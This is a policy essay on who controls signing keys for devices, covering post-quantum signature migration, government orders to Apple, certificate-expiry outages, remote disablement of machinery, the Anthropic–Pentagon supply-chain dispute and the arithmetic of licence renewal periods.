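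A second option is a waiting period that would give readers of a public log time to object. Its length could depend on whether the change tightens or loosens a rule, so that most urgent repairs aren't held up. For a DNA synthesiser, a stricter rule could take effect at once and a looser one after 60 days, because a wrongly approved pathogen does far more damage than a stalled experiment. For a hospital ventilator, the stricter rule should be delayed instead.

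Secure Boot offers a third approach, which is to let owners control the keys. Microsoft required manufacturers of Windows 8 PCs with Intel-type processors to let owners turn Secure Boot off or install their own keys. It forbade manufacturers to let owners turn Secure Boot off on tablets with ARM processors, the kind used in phones. In 2016 two researchers published a Microsoft-signed testing policy that unlocked those tablets.

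Owner-controlled keys protect well against an authority that refuses service, and they are a large part of why Linux users have tolerated Microsoft's position. They are useless for a rule meant to restrain the owner, because a would-be bioterrorist would install a new key. Such a device could instead give its owner a veto by accepting an update only if both the authority and the owner sign it, so neither could loosen the rule alone. The owner could still keep a flawed version by refusing every repair, and to prevent that the authority would need approvals to expire.

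### When the signature algorithm itself needs replacing

The part of a device that checks signatures is often the hardest to change. A contributor to the mailing-list thread *Post-Quantum Cryptography* noted that almost every commercial device starts from code in read-only memory. The public keys are stored there too, or in fuses, tiny links that a manufacturer can set only once. Chips costing about $20 check signatures inside aircraft, satellites and weapons worth millions or billions of dollars, which their owners replace far less often than phones.

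On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased AI models. The weaknesses are in the mathematics, so even correctly written software has them. The companies said there was no immediate threat to the public and that the findings did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers. They told the US government first and consulted it on what to disclose. Their statement does not name the weak algorithms, so a manufacturer in Germany or India has to decide what to replace without knowing which ones are weak.

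If an attacker can forge signatures under the algorithm a device uses, it no longer matters how well the authority guards its key. Splitting the key among several holders, as The Update Framework allows, doesn't help if all of them use the same algorithm, because the attacker can forge every signature. The authority also can't wait until the algorithm is broken and then send a repair, since the device would check that repair with the broken algorithm. The authority has to install the new algorithm while the old one is still secure. If the old one is in read-only memory, somebody has to replace the chip.

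The US National Security Agency made the same point in its 2 December release, which Design & Reuse reprinted as *NSA Advises Immediate Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography to Protect National Security Systems*. It told buyers to prioritize quantum-resistant firmware signatures and hardware roots of trust, because these may be impossible to update after purchase. Stern (2026) had similarly advised in March that new hardware should at least be upgradeable to full quantum resistance, which probably requires a quantum-resistant signature at its root of trust.

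New US national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms from 1 January 2027. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that the deadline for federal agencies has moved from 2035 to 2030. The White House memorandum *Execution of the Migration to Post Quantum Cryptography* (OMB, 2026) notes that agencies have already identified systems that would be too difficult or costly to convert.

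Choosing a replacement algorithm is also difficult, because newer algorithms have had fewer years of attack. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that its researchers, using the model Claude Mythos Preview, had significantly weakened HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers that no production system was using. Days before the December announcement, Anthropic also published work that weakens the mathematics behind ML-DSA, NIST's main post-quantum signature standard. This result is separate from the undisclosed weaknesses and does not break ML-DSA in practice, but Otto quotes the company as "somewhat less confident" in the mathematics over the long run. A manufacturer that had permanently built HAWK into a chip would now be left with a weakened scheme, and one that builds in only ML-DSA is taking a smaller risk of the same kind.

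Hash-based signatures are a more cautious choice for a root key because their security rests only on the hash function, which cryptographers understand better than the newer mathematics. The NSA approves two versions for signing firmware, LMS and XMSS. In both, the signer prepares a hash tree of one-time keys, much like the tree in a transparency log. A tree of height h allows 2ʰ signatures, so a height of 10 gives 1,024, which would last an authority about 25 years at 40 signatures a year. The signer must never use the same one-time key twice, because an attacker could combine the two signatures to forge others. Restoring an old backup of the signing equipment could cause a key to be reused.

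A device could also have two unrelated signature algorithms built in. If it requires valid signatures under both, an attacker has to break both to install a harmful update. If it accepts either one, the authority can still update the device after losing a key, but an attacker needs to break only the weaker algorithm. Requiring both is safer for a machine that could do serious harm, but the authority must then protect two keys, and losing either would end all updates.

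NIST defines crypto agility as the ability to replace cryptographic algorithms, including those in hardware and firmware, without interrupting operations. In proof-checking devices, the proof checker would also have to be replaceable, because some compact zero-knowledge proofs rely on elliptic-curve cryptography, which a large quantum computer could break. Every device would therefore need spare memory and processing power for an algorithm that may not exist yet.

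The 2023 certificates that Microsoft has been installing still use RSA, which a large quantum computer could break. Microsoft and PC makers will soon have to replace these with post-quantum certificates. This time, they will first have to update much of the firmware so that it can check the new type of signature.

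## Government orders to a key holder: Apple and the iPhone

A government that can order the holder of a signing key to use it doesn't need to steal the key. Apple is an obvious target because an iPhone runs only software that Apple has approved, and in most countries people can get apps only from Apple's App Store. A government can order Apple to sign something that weakens a phone's protections, or to withhold something its citizens want. A certification authority for proof-checking devices would face the same two kinds of order. Police might want it to approve an exception to a rule, and a minister might want it to refuse a company or a foreign country.

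### What the FBI asked Apple to sign

In December 2015 Syed Rizwan Farook and his wife killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California, and died in a shootout with police. The FBI had Farook's work phone, an iPhone 5c owned by San Bernardino County. It had a warrant and the county's consent to search the phone, but it didn't have the passcode. The phone imposed growing delays between wrong guesses and might erase its data after the tenth.

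On 16 February 2016, Magistrate Judge Sheri Pym of the US District Court for the Central District of California signed the *Order Compelling Apple, Inc. to Assist Agents in Search* (2016). It required Apple to disable the iPhone's erase function, let the FBI enter passcodes electronically and remove any delay that the software added between guesses. The order suggested that Apple supply a signed file that would run in the phone's temporary memory and work only on that phone. Apple could load the file on its own premises and give the FBI remote access.

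Apple designed the phone's hardware so that each guess takes about 80 milliseconds. Without the added delays between guesses, the FBI could have tried all 10,000 four-digit codes in about 13 minutes and all one million six-digit codes in about 22 hours. The FBI therefore needed Apple's signature on a program that would let it keep guessing, but it did not need to break the phone's encryption.

The government relied on the All Writs Act of 1789, which lets federal courts issue orders they need to do their work, if those orders are "agreeable to the usages and principles of law". In 1977 the Supreme Court used the Act to make the New York Telephone Company help install a device that recorded dialled numbers. Courts applying that decision consider how closely the company is connected to the case, how much the order would burden it and whether its help is necessary.

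Apple's control of the signature counted against it on two of these points. The US Attorney's Office for the Central District of California's *Government's Reply in Support of Motion to Compel* (2016) argued that Apple remained close to its phones long after selling them because they would run only software it had signed, and that nobody else could do the job for the same reason. As for the burden, Apple had estimated that the work would take six to ten of its more than 100,000 employees two to four weeks. Prosecutors also cited a 1980 case in which an appeals court upheld an order making a telephone company program its computers to trace calls.

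In its reply brief, Apple (2016) said that the telephone companies had only used tracing functions they already had, and that in a similar case the programming took less than a minute. Apple, by contrast, would have to design and test a new operating system that it considered too dangerous to create. It also argued that Congress had considered requiring this kind of help and had declined.

The two sides disagreed about whether the software could threaten other phones. Prosecutors said that its signature would cover the unique number of Farook's phone, so an altered copy would not run on any other. Apple's engineer Erik Neuenschwander replied that Apple adds that number at the end of the process, and that preparing the finished software for another phone would probably take only minutes. Both points seem right. A thief who stole only the file could not have used it on a second phone, but Apple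 could easily have signed it again, and other courts could have ordered it to. James Comey, the FBI's director, told Congress that he would "of course" seek such orders in future cases, so the likeliest danger was a series of lawful orders, each for one phone.

### Can a signature be compelled speech?

Apple also argued that the order violated the First Amendment, which generally prevents the US government from forcing people to express views they reject. EFF, the digital rights group, developed the argument in a brief for 46 technologists, including two inventors of the mathematics behind digital signatures. It argued that a signature communicates Apple's endorsement of the code, so the order was like making Apple write and sign a letter in favour of weaker security. Prosecutors replied that the software was functional and that any effect on speech was incidental.

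A signature tells people who made the software and also makes a machine run it. No court decided which of these functions mattered more in this case. The First Amendment argument would probably be of little use to a certification authority run by a government, because the amendment protects private speakers. Many other countries have no comparable rule against compelled speech.

In a footnote to their brief, the prosecutors made a larger threat, which was to demand Apple's source code and "private electronic signature". They wrote that the FBI could not change the phone's software without them. They had not demanded these because they expected Apple to like that even less, but offered this as an alternative if Apple wanted to do less work. They cited a case in which an appeals court upheld penalties against an email provider that had failed to hand over an encryption key. Apple called the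 security implications catastrophic.

If the FBI had obtained Apple's signing key, it could have approved software for any iPhone without asking Apple again. A certification authority should therefore keep its key in hardware that cannot export it. A court could still order the authority to produce individual signatures, but the authority would know about each order and could contest it.

### Why the case set no precedent

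A judge in New York reached the opposite conclusion from Pym's while the California dispute was under way. On 29 February, in *In re Order Requiring Apple, Inc*, Orenstein (2016) refused to order Apple to help unlock an iPhone 5s belonging to Jun Feng, who had pleaded guilty in a drug case. Because the phone ran older software, Apple could get past the passcode without writing a new operating system, and it had given such help in at least 70 earlier cases. Orenstein held that the All Writs Act does not let courts grant a power that Congress has considered and not adopted. He also found that all three factors from the telephone case favoured Apple. About a dozen similar disputes were pending around the country.

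The California court was due to hear Apple's objections on 22 March. According to Choi (2017), the government asked for a delay on 21 March because an outside party might be able to open the phone, and on 28 March it reported that it had got in. On 29 March, *Order Vacating February 16, 2016 Order* (Pym, 2016) withdrew the order and denied both sides' motions as moot.

The government appealed against the New York decision, but someone supplied that phone's passcode in April, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *In re Order Requiring Apple Inc*. Orenstein's reasoning can still persuade other judges, but a magistrate judge's ruling does not bind them. Neither case settled whether a US court can make a company sign software against its will. The government also avoided the risk of losing on appeal. A certification authority's disputes with the government could likewise each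 end before a higher court can rule.

### Britain's secret notice

The British dispute concerns Advanced Data Protection, an optional iCloud feature that keeps the keys to most of a person's backups and files only on their devices. Without it, Apple holds the keys and can decrypt the data when it receives a valid legal demand.

Section 253 of Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016 lets a minister give a company a technical capability notice, an order to maintain the ability to help with investigations. The notice can cover removing encryption that the company itself applied, and it can apply to companies based abroad. A senior judge must approve the notice, and the company may not reveal that it exists without the minister's permission.

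*The Washington Post* reported in February 2025 that Apple had received such a notice and that it covered users worldwide. Apple withdrew Advanced Data Protection from new British users later that month. It told existing users that they would eventually have to turn the feature off, but could not tell them about the notice. *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* (Martin, 2026) reports that the withdrawal appears to have effectively put Apple in compliance. But if the notice covered users worldwide, as reported, removing the feature only in Britain would not have satisfied it.

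The American government objected. President Trump compared the demand to something people hear about in China, and Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, expressed "grave concern" and ordered a legal review. The notice might affect Americans, but Apple could not discuss it with the US Congress, and the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a British court for national security cases, ruled that it had no power to let Apple do so, according to Computer Weekly.

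In August 2025 Gabbard announced that Britain had agreed to drop the demand. Within weeks Britain issued another notice, which the *Financial Times* reported was limited to British users. *Apple fights the UK's narrowed iCloud backdoor order* (Constantin, 2026) describes Apple's return to the tribunal to challenge the new notice. American pressure seems to have protected American users, but it did little for British users.

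### Twenty-one months of neither confirming nor denying

The British government asked the Investigatory Powers Tribunal to keep the existence of Apple's first case and the names of the parties secret. The tribunal rejected that request in April 2025. The government still would not confirm that the notice existed. It refused to do so in reply to a freedom of information request, and the information regulator accepted that refusal in February 2026 (ICO's *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026)).

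On 19 November 2026, the judges Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026) confirmed that Apple had received a technical capability notice. They had heard the dispute in three parts: one in public, one without the campaign groups that had brought a parallel case, and one without those groups or Apple. A lawyer appointed by the tribunal argued for the excluded parties. According to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026), the judges inferred that officials had authorised newspaper briefings about the notice, so confirming it would tell hostile actors little. They accepted that publishing the notice's contents would damage national security.

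The tribunal has not decided whether the notice is lawful. The parties expect a hearing on that question in the first half of 2027. As of 21 November 2026, new British users still could not turn on Advanced Data Protection, and Apple had set no date for existing users to turn it off.

The British government argues that judges can already authorise police to search a home or open a parcel, and that the same should apply to online data. After the ruling, a spokesperson told Martin that the notice only requires Apple to keep providing help it has given for years, and that such decisions belong with elected governments and independent judges, "not in the boardrooms of technology companies". Apple says it has never built a backdoor and never will. The campaign groups warn, according to their law firm, Leigh Day, that weaker encryption would particularly endanger political dissidents and religious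 and LGBT+ communities.

Most iCloud users have never turned on the feature and already leave their keys with Apple, as the government says, but intruders and other governments could also reach keys that Apple holds. The argument that the government is elected is even weaker, because voters could not hold ministers to account for an order that the ministers refused to acknowledge for 21 months.

Britain's power goes further than the San Bernardino order because it lets the government control a company's design before any particular investigation begins. A similar notice could require a certification authority to have a way of signing exceptions, even if its founders had deliberately left one out.

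### Australia's ban on "systemic weakness"

Australia's Assistance and Access Act, passed in December 2018, is meant to allow orders about particular suspects while protecting everyone else. Police and intelligence agencies can ask a company for voluntary help, or order it to give help it can already provide. The attorney-general, with the communications minister's approval, can order a company to build a new capability. The help can include installing software or removing electronic protection. A company that refuses an order risks a fine of about A$10 million, and anyone at the company who reveals an order without permission risks five years in prison.

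The government argued that encryption was affecting nine in ten priority cases at ASIO, its domestic intelligence agency. It also pointed to the Act's main safeguard, which bars orders that would make a company build a "systemic weakness" or stop it from repairing one.

The Act defines a systemic weakness as one that affects "a whole class of technology", excluding a weakness that a company selectively introduces into technology connected with a particular person. But it does not define "class", which could mean all phones, all iPhones or one iPhone model running one version of its software. Apple had called an earlier draft dangerously ambiguous. Parliament added the definition of systemic weakness just before the vote, but this only partly addressed Apple's complaint.

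It is unclear whether Australian law would allow an order for the San Bernardino software. An Australian official could say that a file signed for Farook's phone alone was selective and therefore allowed. Apple could reply that another clause forbids even a targeted weakness if it is likely to jeopardise other people's information, meaning that it creates a material risk that an unauthorised person could get at that information. The FBI and Apple disagreed about that risk in 2016, and under the Australian law the two sides would probably have to argue about it in secret.

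A company facing an order to build something new can ask for a technical expert and a retired judge to assess it, and the attorney-general must consider their report. In 2020 James Renwick, the official who then reviewed Australia's security laws, recommended that an independent body approve compulsory orders and that Parliament clarify the definition of "systemic weakness". For a certification authority, a ban on systemic weakness would be more useful if it listed the forbidden acts, such as signing a checker that accepts false proofs or issuing an update that is not in the public log.

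### Orders and pressure to withhold

Governments have also used Apple's control over apps to block software. Many people in China use virtual private networks (VPNs), which route internet traffic through another server, to reach websites that the state blocks. In 2017 Apple removed 674 VPN apps from its Chinese store. The government required VPN operators to be licensed and presented the rule as ordinary telecommunications regulation. Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, said the company would rather not remove apps but had to follow the law wherever it did business. US senators and VPN companies answered that Apple was helping the state censor the internet. The critics had the better argument about the rule's purpose, but Apple might have had to leave one of its largest markets to refuse.

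The HKmap.live app showed where police and protesters were during Hong Kong's 2019 protests. Apple first rejected it, then approved it in early October and removed it within a week, shortly after the Chinese Communist Party's newspaper attacked the approval. Cook told employees that Hong Kong's cybercrime police had reported that people used the app to target individual officers and to commit crimes where no police were present. The developer replied that there was no evidence of this, and Charles Mok, a Hong Kong legislator, said that residents used the app to avoid danger. Nobody produced a court order. People could still open the map as a website, which did not need Apple's approval.

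On 2 October 2025, Apple removed ICEBlock, an app that let Americans report sightings of immigration officers, from the App Store after Attorney General Pam Bondi demanded it. A gunman had fired at an immigration office in Dallas the week before, and Bondi said the app put officers at risk. Apple said it had acted on safety information from law enforcement. The developer, Joshua Aaron, answered that the app was protected speech and no different from apps that warn drivers about speed traps.

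The fear for officers' safety was reasonable in both cases, but neither government had to prove to a judge that the app caused the danger. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the US Supreme Court unanimously confirmed that officials may try to persuade a company to drop a speaker but may not coerce it. Aaron sued Bondi and other officials in December 2025, arguing that they had coerced Apple. Only Apple could have refused the demand, and it did not go to court.

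People who had already installed ICEBlock could generally keep using it, because Apple had stopped only new downloads. A certification authority could also stop existing devices, by refusing to renew their approvals, and it could describe a politically motivated refusal as a safety judgment. Applicants would need written reasons, a deadline for a decision and the right to appeal on their own behalf, because the authority might prefer not to contest the government's demand.

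### Which protections hold

Splitting the signing key among countries is the strongest protection against an order to sign. If five keyholders are in different countries and three must sign to approve, two governments acting together can neither force an approval nor block one. To resist any m governments acting together, an authority needs at least 2m + 1 keyholders in different countries and must require m + 1 of them to sign.

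That calculation assumes that each government can put pressure on only one keyholder. But Britain gave its notice to an American company, and China could put pressure on Apple because Apple sells and makes phones there. A keyholder with most of its customers in another country should count as partly under that country's control. A split key also fails if keyholders approve whatever they receive, because one keyholder under a secret order could present a harmful update to the others as a routine repair.

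If a government ordered the authority to sign and log an update, a public log would show the update, but a gag order could prevent the authority from explaining the entry.

A warrant canary is a regular public statement that a company has received no secret order. The company stops publishing it if an order arrives. Apple stated in its first transparency report, in November 2013, that it had never received an order under Section 215 of the Patriot Act, an American surveillance law. It left the statement out of later reports, and outsiders could not tell whether it had received an order or had just changed its wording. Australia has made it a crime to reveal whether certain warrants for journalists' data exist, so a canary about those warrants would be illegal there. Even a working canary would not tell a device's owner which update to distrust.

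A company can also design its products so that it cannot comply. Prosecutors noted in 2016 that Apple was reportedly redesigning the iPhone this way, and Advanced Data Protection does the same for backups. A device could require its owner's passcode before accepting an update, so that Apple's signature alone could not weaken a locked phone. These designs work well against a demand for help with one device, but Britain's notice shows that a state may be able to forbid them. They are also harder for a certification authority to adopt, because an authority that cannot sign changes cannot repair a faulty checker.

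Judicial review helped in both the American and British disputes, though slowly. In California, Apple had five business days to object and argued its case in public. In Britain, almost two years passed before it was officially established that a notice existed, and new users could not get the feature for nearly all of that time. An authority's rules should therefore specify whether an order takes effect while a challenge is pending. Courts also have little to review when a company gives in to an informal request, such as a phone call from an official.

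| Protection | Secret order to sign | Pressure to withhold | Two governments at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key split between countries | Holds if the other keyholders check what they sign | Holds until governments control enough keyholders to block | Three of five holds if each controls only one keyholder |
| Public log | Exposes the signature but does not stop it | Helps only if the authority logs applications | Exposes both governments' approvals but stops neither |
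| Warrant canary | May hint at an order, where the law allows it | Little help against informal pressure | Cannot show which government acted |
| Inability to comply | Holds unless the state can order a redesign | Holds only if approval cannot lapse or be withdrawn | Fails where either government can ban the design |
| Judicial review | Can work if the holder may sue, but slowly | Needs a decision that someone can challenge | Neither country's courts can cancel the other's order |

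When governments disagree, Apple has usually treated each country separately. It withdrew Advanced Data Protection in Britain but kept it elsewhere, and it removed VPN apps only from its Chinese store. A certification authority could also publish different specifications for different countries. This would stop one government from setting the rules for everyone, but would leave people with less protection from their own governments.

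The Australian Act gives a company a defence if complying with an order in a foreign country would break that country's law. A country that hosts a keyholder could therefore make it illegal to sign, or to refuse to sign, on foreign orders. The keyholder could use that law as a defence in an Australian court, but a government without a similar rule could still punish the keyholder's staff or seize its local assets.

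## Machines that stop when approval lapses or is withdrawn

ICEBlock generally kept working for people who had already installed it. Other products stop working when a certificate expires, a server no longer responds or the supplier switches them off, though the largest known stoppages were accidental.

### Certificates that expired unnoticed

At 4:30 am on 6 December 2018, the British mobile network O2 lost its data services. Ofcom's *Decision to conclude investigation O2 network outage* attributes the failure to software from the Swedish supplier Ericsson, which said that a certificate in two versions of the software had expired. Daffron and Quantrill's *Expired certificates to blame in O2 outage* (2018) reports 25 million affected customers, and ITPro's *O2 outage* reports 32 million. The higher figure probably includes customers of other brands that use O2's network.

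The same fault hit SoftBank in Japan and other networks in an estimated 11 countries, according to Tech Monitor (2018). O2's customers had no mobile data for almost 24 hours. SoftBank recovered in under five hours by going back to an older version of the software. bit-tech's *Ericsson certificate expiry downs mobile data networks* relayed unconfirmed reports from engineers that the expired certificate also blocked remote administration, so that someone had to visit each system to repair it. A certification authority should ensure that a device with a lapsed approval can still receive a new one.

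Mozilla made a similar mistake with Firefox add-ons, small programs that extend the browser. Firefox accepts an add-on only if Mozilla has signed it, which helps keep out malicious ones. On 3 May 2019, an intermediate certificate behind nearly all those signatures expired, and add-ons stopped working for millions of people. *Firefox Add-On Outage Technical Report* (Saint-Andre and Miller, 2019) found that Mozilla had already created a replacement and planned to deploy it, but had not foreseen what the expiry would do. Mozilla had earlier told Firefox to ignore expiry dates on the certificates for individual add-ons. *Add-Ons Outage Post-Mortem Result* (Mozilla, 2019) explains that this left staff confused about whether Firefox still checked the expiry date of the intermediate certificate. Nobody had tested how the browser would behave on future dates.

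Firefox checked add-ons about once a day, so they failed at different times on different computers. According to BTW Media, Mozilla sent a first fix less than nine hours after learning of the problem. The fix went through a channel built for running studies on users, which reached only people who had allowed Mozilla to collect their data. Some people turned on data collection just to get the fix, and Mozilla later deleted what it had gathered. Older versions of Firefox needed separate repairs.

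The add-ons failed closed, but the browser kept running without them. Tor Browser, a version of Firefox for people who need anonymity, lost NoScript, an add-on that blocks potentially dangerous code on web pages. Tor Browser users could therefore keep browsing with less protection than they expected. Designers have to consider what a component was protecting when it stops.

Google's Chromecast plays video from a phone on a television. On 9 March 2025, apps began rejecting the second-generation Chromecast and the Chromecast Audio, both released in 2015, because a ten-year certificate used to prove that they were genuine had expired. The devices still worked, but phones no longer accepted their attestation. Google started sending out a fix within days, but owners who had reset their devices to try to solve the problem had to wait longer.

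A manufacturer could have found all three faults by setting a test device's clock forward. A certification authority could require that test before it approves a model and repeat it each year while the model is in use.

### Apple's slow server

On 12 November 2020, Mac owners had trouble opening apps, although no certificate had expired. When somebody opens an app, a Mac may check with Apple that the developer's certificate is still valid. Apple designed this check to let the app open if the Mac was offline. That day Apple's server was reachable but extremely slow, so apps hung while Macs waited for a response. Some owners found that disconnecting from the internet solved the problem. Apple fixed the server within hours.

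The failure drew attention to what these checks revealed. The Mac sent them unencrypted, so an internet provider could see them too. They identified the developer's certificate and usually not the particular app, but the certificate can be enough to identify the app when a developer makes only one well-known program, as the makers of Tor Browser do. Apple said it had never combined the checks with information about users. It promised to stop logging network addresses, encrypt the checks and let owners turn them off, but it apparently never added the option to turn them off.

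Like attestation reports, requests for a new licence would show the authority which machines are running. Daily requests would give it a fairly complete record of a factory's or an army's machines, but requests every few months would reveal much less.

### One faulty update, 8.5 million machines

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs deep inside Windows. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, it sent customers a file of new rules for detecting attacks. The rules used 21 pieces of information, but the program on customers' machines supplied only 20. When the program tried to read the missing one, Windows crashed. CrowdStrike's checking tool had passed the file because of a bug.

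CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that by then it had crashed about 8.5 million machines, less than 1% of all Windows computers. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed operations. Many machines crashed again whenever they restarted, so staff had to delete the file from each one by hand, often after finding a recovery key for its encrypted disk. CrowdStrike reported that about 99% of its customers' machines were back online after ten days.

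Some CrowdStrike customers had chosen to receive new versions of the program late, so that others would find the faults first. This did not protect them, because CrowdStrike treated rule files as data and sent them to everyone at once. A new specification for a proof-checking device would also be a file of rules, so the authority would repeat CrowdStrike's mistake if it staged updates to the proof checker but not to the specification.

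CrowdStrike now releases such files in stages. If a first stage had reached 1% of the affected machines, about 85,000 would have crashed before anyone noticed. But CrowdStrike had a reason to hurry, because customers are exposed to an attack until they get the rule that detects it.

### Disablement on purpose

In spring 2022, Russian troops took 27 pieces of farm machinery, worth nearly $5 million, from a John Deere dealer in occupied Melitopol, Ukraine. CNN reported that the thieves moved some of it to Chechnya, more than 1,000 kilometres away, and found it remotely locked. The account relies largely on a Ukrainian businessman whom CNN did not name, but the events it describes are technically unsurprising. Few people outside Russia objected, but the same lock would work equally well against a farmer in a dispute with the manufacturer.

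Koleje Dolnośląskie, a Polish regional railway, had a dispute of roughly that kind. It hired an independent workshop to service trains made by the Polish company Newag, and in 2022 several of them would not start after servicing. The workshop hired three security researchers from the group Dragon Sector, who found code that disabled a train if it stood still for long enough. In some trains, the code contained the coordinates of competitors' workshops. Newag denied adding the code, suggested that somebody had tampered with the software, and sued the researchers and the workshop. There is strong evidence that the locks existed, but who wrote them is disputed, although Newag had the most obvious motive.

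In November 2024, owners of some solar inverters in the United States and elsewhere found that the machines had stopped working. An inverter turns a solar panel's output into current that a building can use. The manufacturer, Deye of China, had given an American company, Sol-Ark, exclusive rights to sell its products in the United States, and the blocked inverters had reached customers through other sellers. Deye reportedly blamed an automatic authorisation check, but Deye would still have decided what the check required. Nobody has published a reliable count of the affected inverters.

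There is much less evidence of a "kill switch" in the F-35, an American fighter that many allied air forces fly. The claim spread in March 2025, when European governments were worried about American support. The Pentagon office that runs the programme said there was no such switch, and nobody has publicly produced evidence of one. The aircraft do depend on the United States for software updates, spare parts and data about enemy radars. By withholding these, Washington could make the aircraft gradually less useful, but it could not disable one in flight. Reuters reported in May 2025 that American experts had found undocumented radios in some Chinese inverters. This is also a reason for suspicion, but it is not evidence that anybody had used the radios. Chinese officials have similar fears about American AI chips.

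### Is a supplier with influence a security risk?

American courts considered that question in 2026, in a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. Anthropic's terms barred the Pentagon from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon demanded permission for all lawful uses, and Anthropic refused. On 3 March, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth formally designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's chief information officer then ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.

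The Pentagon feared that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. A Pentagon official also said Anthropic's leaders had told him that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to its limits. Thayer (2026) defended the Pentagon's position in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, arguing that a supplier that reserves control over lawful military uses makes operations harder to plan.

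In August Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims under one of the laws. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) says it was undisputed that Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had deployed it. Anthropic's limits on use existed only in the contract. To change Claude's behaviour, Anthropic would have to train a new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers would test before using. The government had largely dropped its claim about backdoor access and relied mainly on its lack of trust in Anthropic. Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising the government's views on AI. She also noted that days before the designation, Hegseth had threatened to compel Anthropic to supply Claude as a product essential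 to national security.

On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon under the other law, which defines a supply-chain risk partly as the risk that somebody will "manipulate" a system in order to "deny" or disrupt its operation. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis by a trade group that supported Anthropic in court, says the majority gave these words their dictionary meanings, which require no bad motive. A supplier's continuing influence over its product could therefore be a security risk even if the supplier was open about it.

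The majority also rejected the retaliation claim, noting that the Pentagon had kept working with Anthropic through years of public advocacy and acted only when the contract talks failed (quoted in Reason, *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree*, 2026).

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, concluding that Congress had written the law to stop "nefarious actors" who use deception. She warned that under the majority's reading, any contractor becomes a risk if it is willing and able to enforce limits that the Pentagon considers unreasonable.

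The government pointed out in a filing that the rulings concern different laws (MLex, *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation*, 2026), so both can stand for now. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in November, and Morse thought the full court would probably agree to rehear it (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

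Lin's ruling is more convincing about the fear of sudden disablement, since Anthropic could not reach the deployed model. That fear would be much better founded with a certification authority whose devices need regular renewals. If the majority's reading survives, such an authority might count as a supply-chain risk merely for being willing to enforce its published rules against the Pentagon. Other governments could reach the same conclusion about an authority based in the United States.

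### How long should a licence last?

A device that gets no answer to a renewal request may be unable to distinguish a breakdown at the authority from a refusal. A longer licence therefore keeps the device running through longer outages, but it also makes the authority wait longer to stop the device by refusing renewal.

Suppose an authority has issued 90-day licences to 100,000 devices, with renewal dates spread evenly, and then stops issuing renewals for 9 days. If each device renews only on the day its licence expires, about 1,111 licences run out every day. By the end of the ninth day, 10,000 devices, or 10%, have stopped.

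Now suppose each device first tries to renew 14 days before expiry and keeps trying. When the authority stops responding, every device has between 14 and 90 days left. About 11,800 devices try to renew during the 9 days and fail, but none stop, because each still has at least 5 days left when the authority starts responding again.

More generally, let L be the length of the licence, E the number of days before expiry when renewal starts, and T the length of the silence. No device stops if T is no longer than E. If T is between E and L, the share that stops is (T − E) / (L − E). For devices that renew 90-day licences 14 days early, a 30-day silence would stop 16/76, or about 21%.

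If no separate revocation message gets through, a device under the same licences keeps running for between E and L days after the authority decides to refuse it. The average is (L + E) / 2 days.

| Licence | Renewal starts | Stopped by 9 days' silence | Stopped by 30 days' silence | Refused device runs on average | Refused device runs at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 14 days early | None | All | 22 days | 30 days |
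| 90 days | At expiry | 10% | 33% | 45 days | 90 days |
| 90 days | 14 days early | None | 21% | 52 days | 90 days |
| 90 days | 45 days early | None | None | About 68 days | 90 days |
| 365 days | 14 days early | None | About 5% | About 190 days | 365 days |

Renewing licences earlier is usually better protection than making them longer. If devices renew 45 days before expiry instead of 14, all of them can keep running through a month without renewals. A refused device then runs about 16 days longer on average, but the maximum doesn't change. With a one-year licence renewed 14 days early, a month without renewals would still stop some devices, and a dangerous one could run for a year.

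The calculation fails if all the devices depend on one certificate with one expiry date, as Firefox's add-ons did, because then either all of them stop or none do. Licences can also expire together if a manufacturer activates a large batch on the same day, so the authority should vary their lengths slightly. Somebody who wants to stop the devices could also attack the authority's servers, and its staff would then have the length of the early renewal period to restore service.

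### What should a device do without approval?

Renewing a licence earlier only postpones the decision about what happens when it runs out, for which designers have several options. Staged rollout can limit the damage when an approved update is faulty.

| Response | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fail open | The device carries on normally | An owner can escape revocation by disconnecting it |
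| Reduced function | Only a limited set of uses remains | Somebody has to choose the essential uses in advance |
| Grace period | The device warns its owner and runs for a fixed time | A refused device gets the same extra time |
| Local override | An authorised person on site can restart the device | That person may be the one the rule restrains |
| Staged rollout | A few devices receive each update first | The last devices wait longest for an urgent repair |

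A grace period lets a device run for the same total time as early renewal does. A device with a 76-day licence and 14 days' grace can run for 90 days, as can one with a 90-day licence that it starts renewing 14 days early. The practical difference is that a warning during the grace period may get the owner to act.

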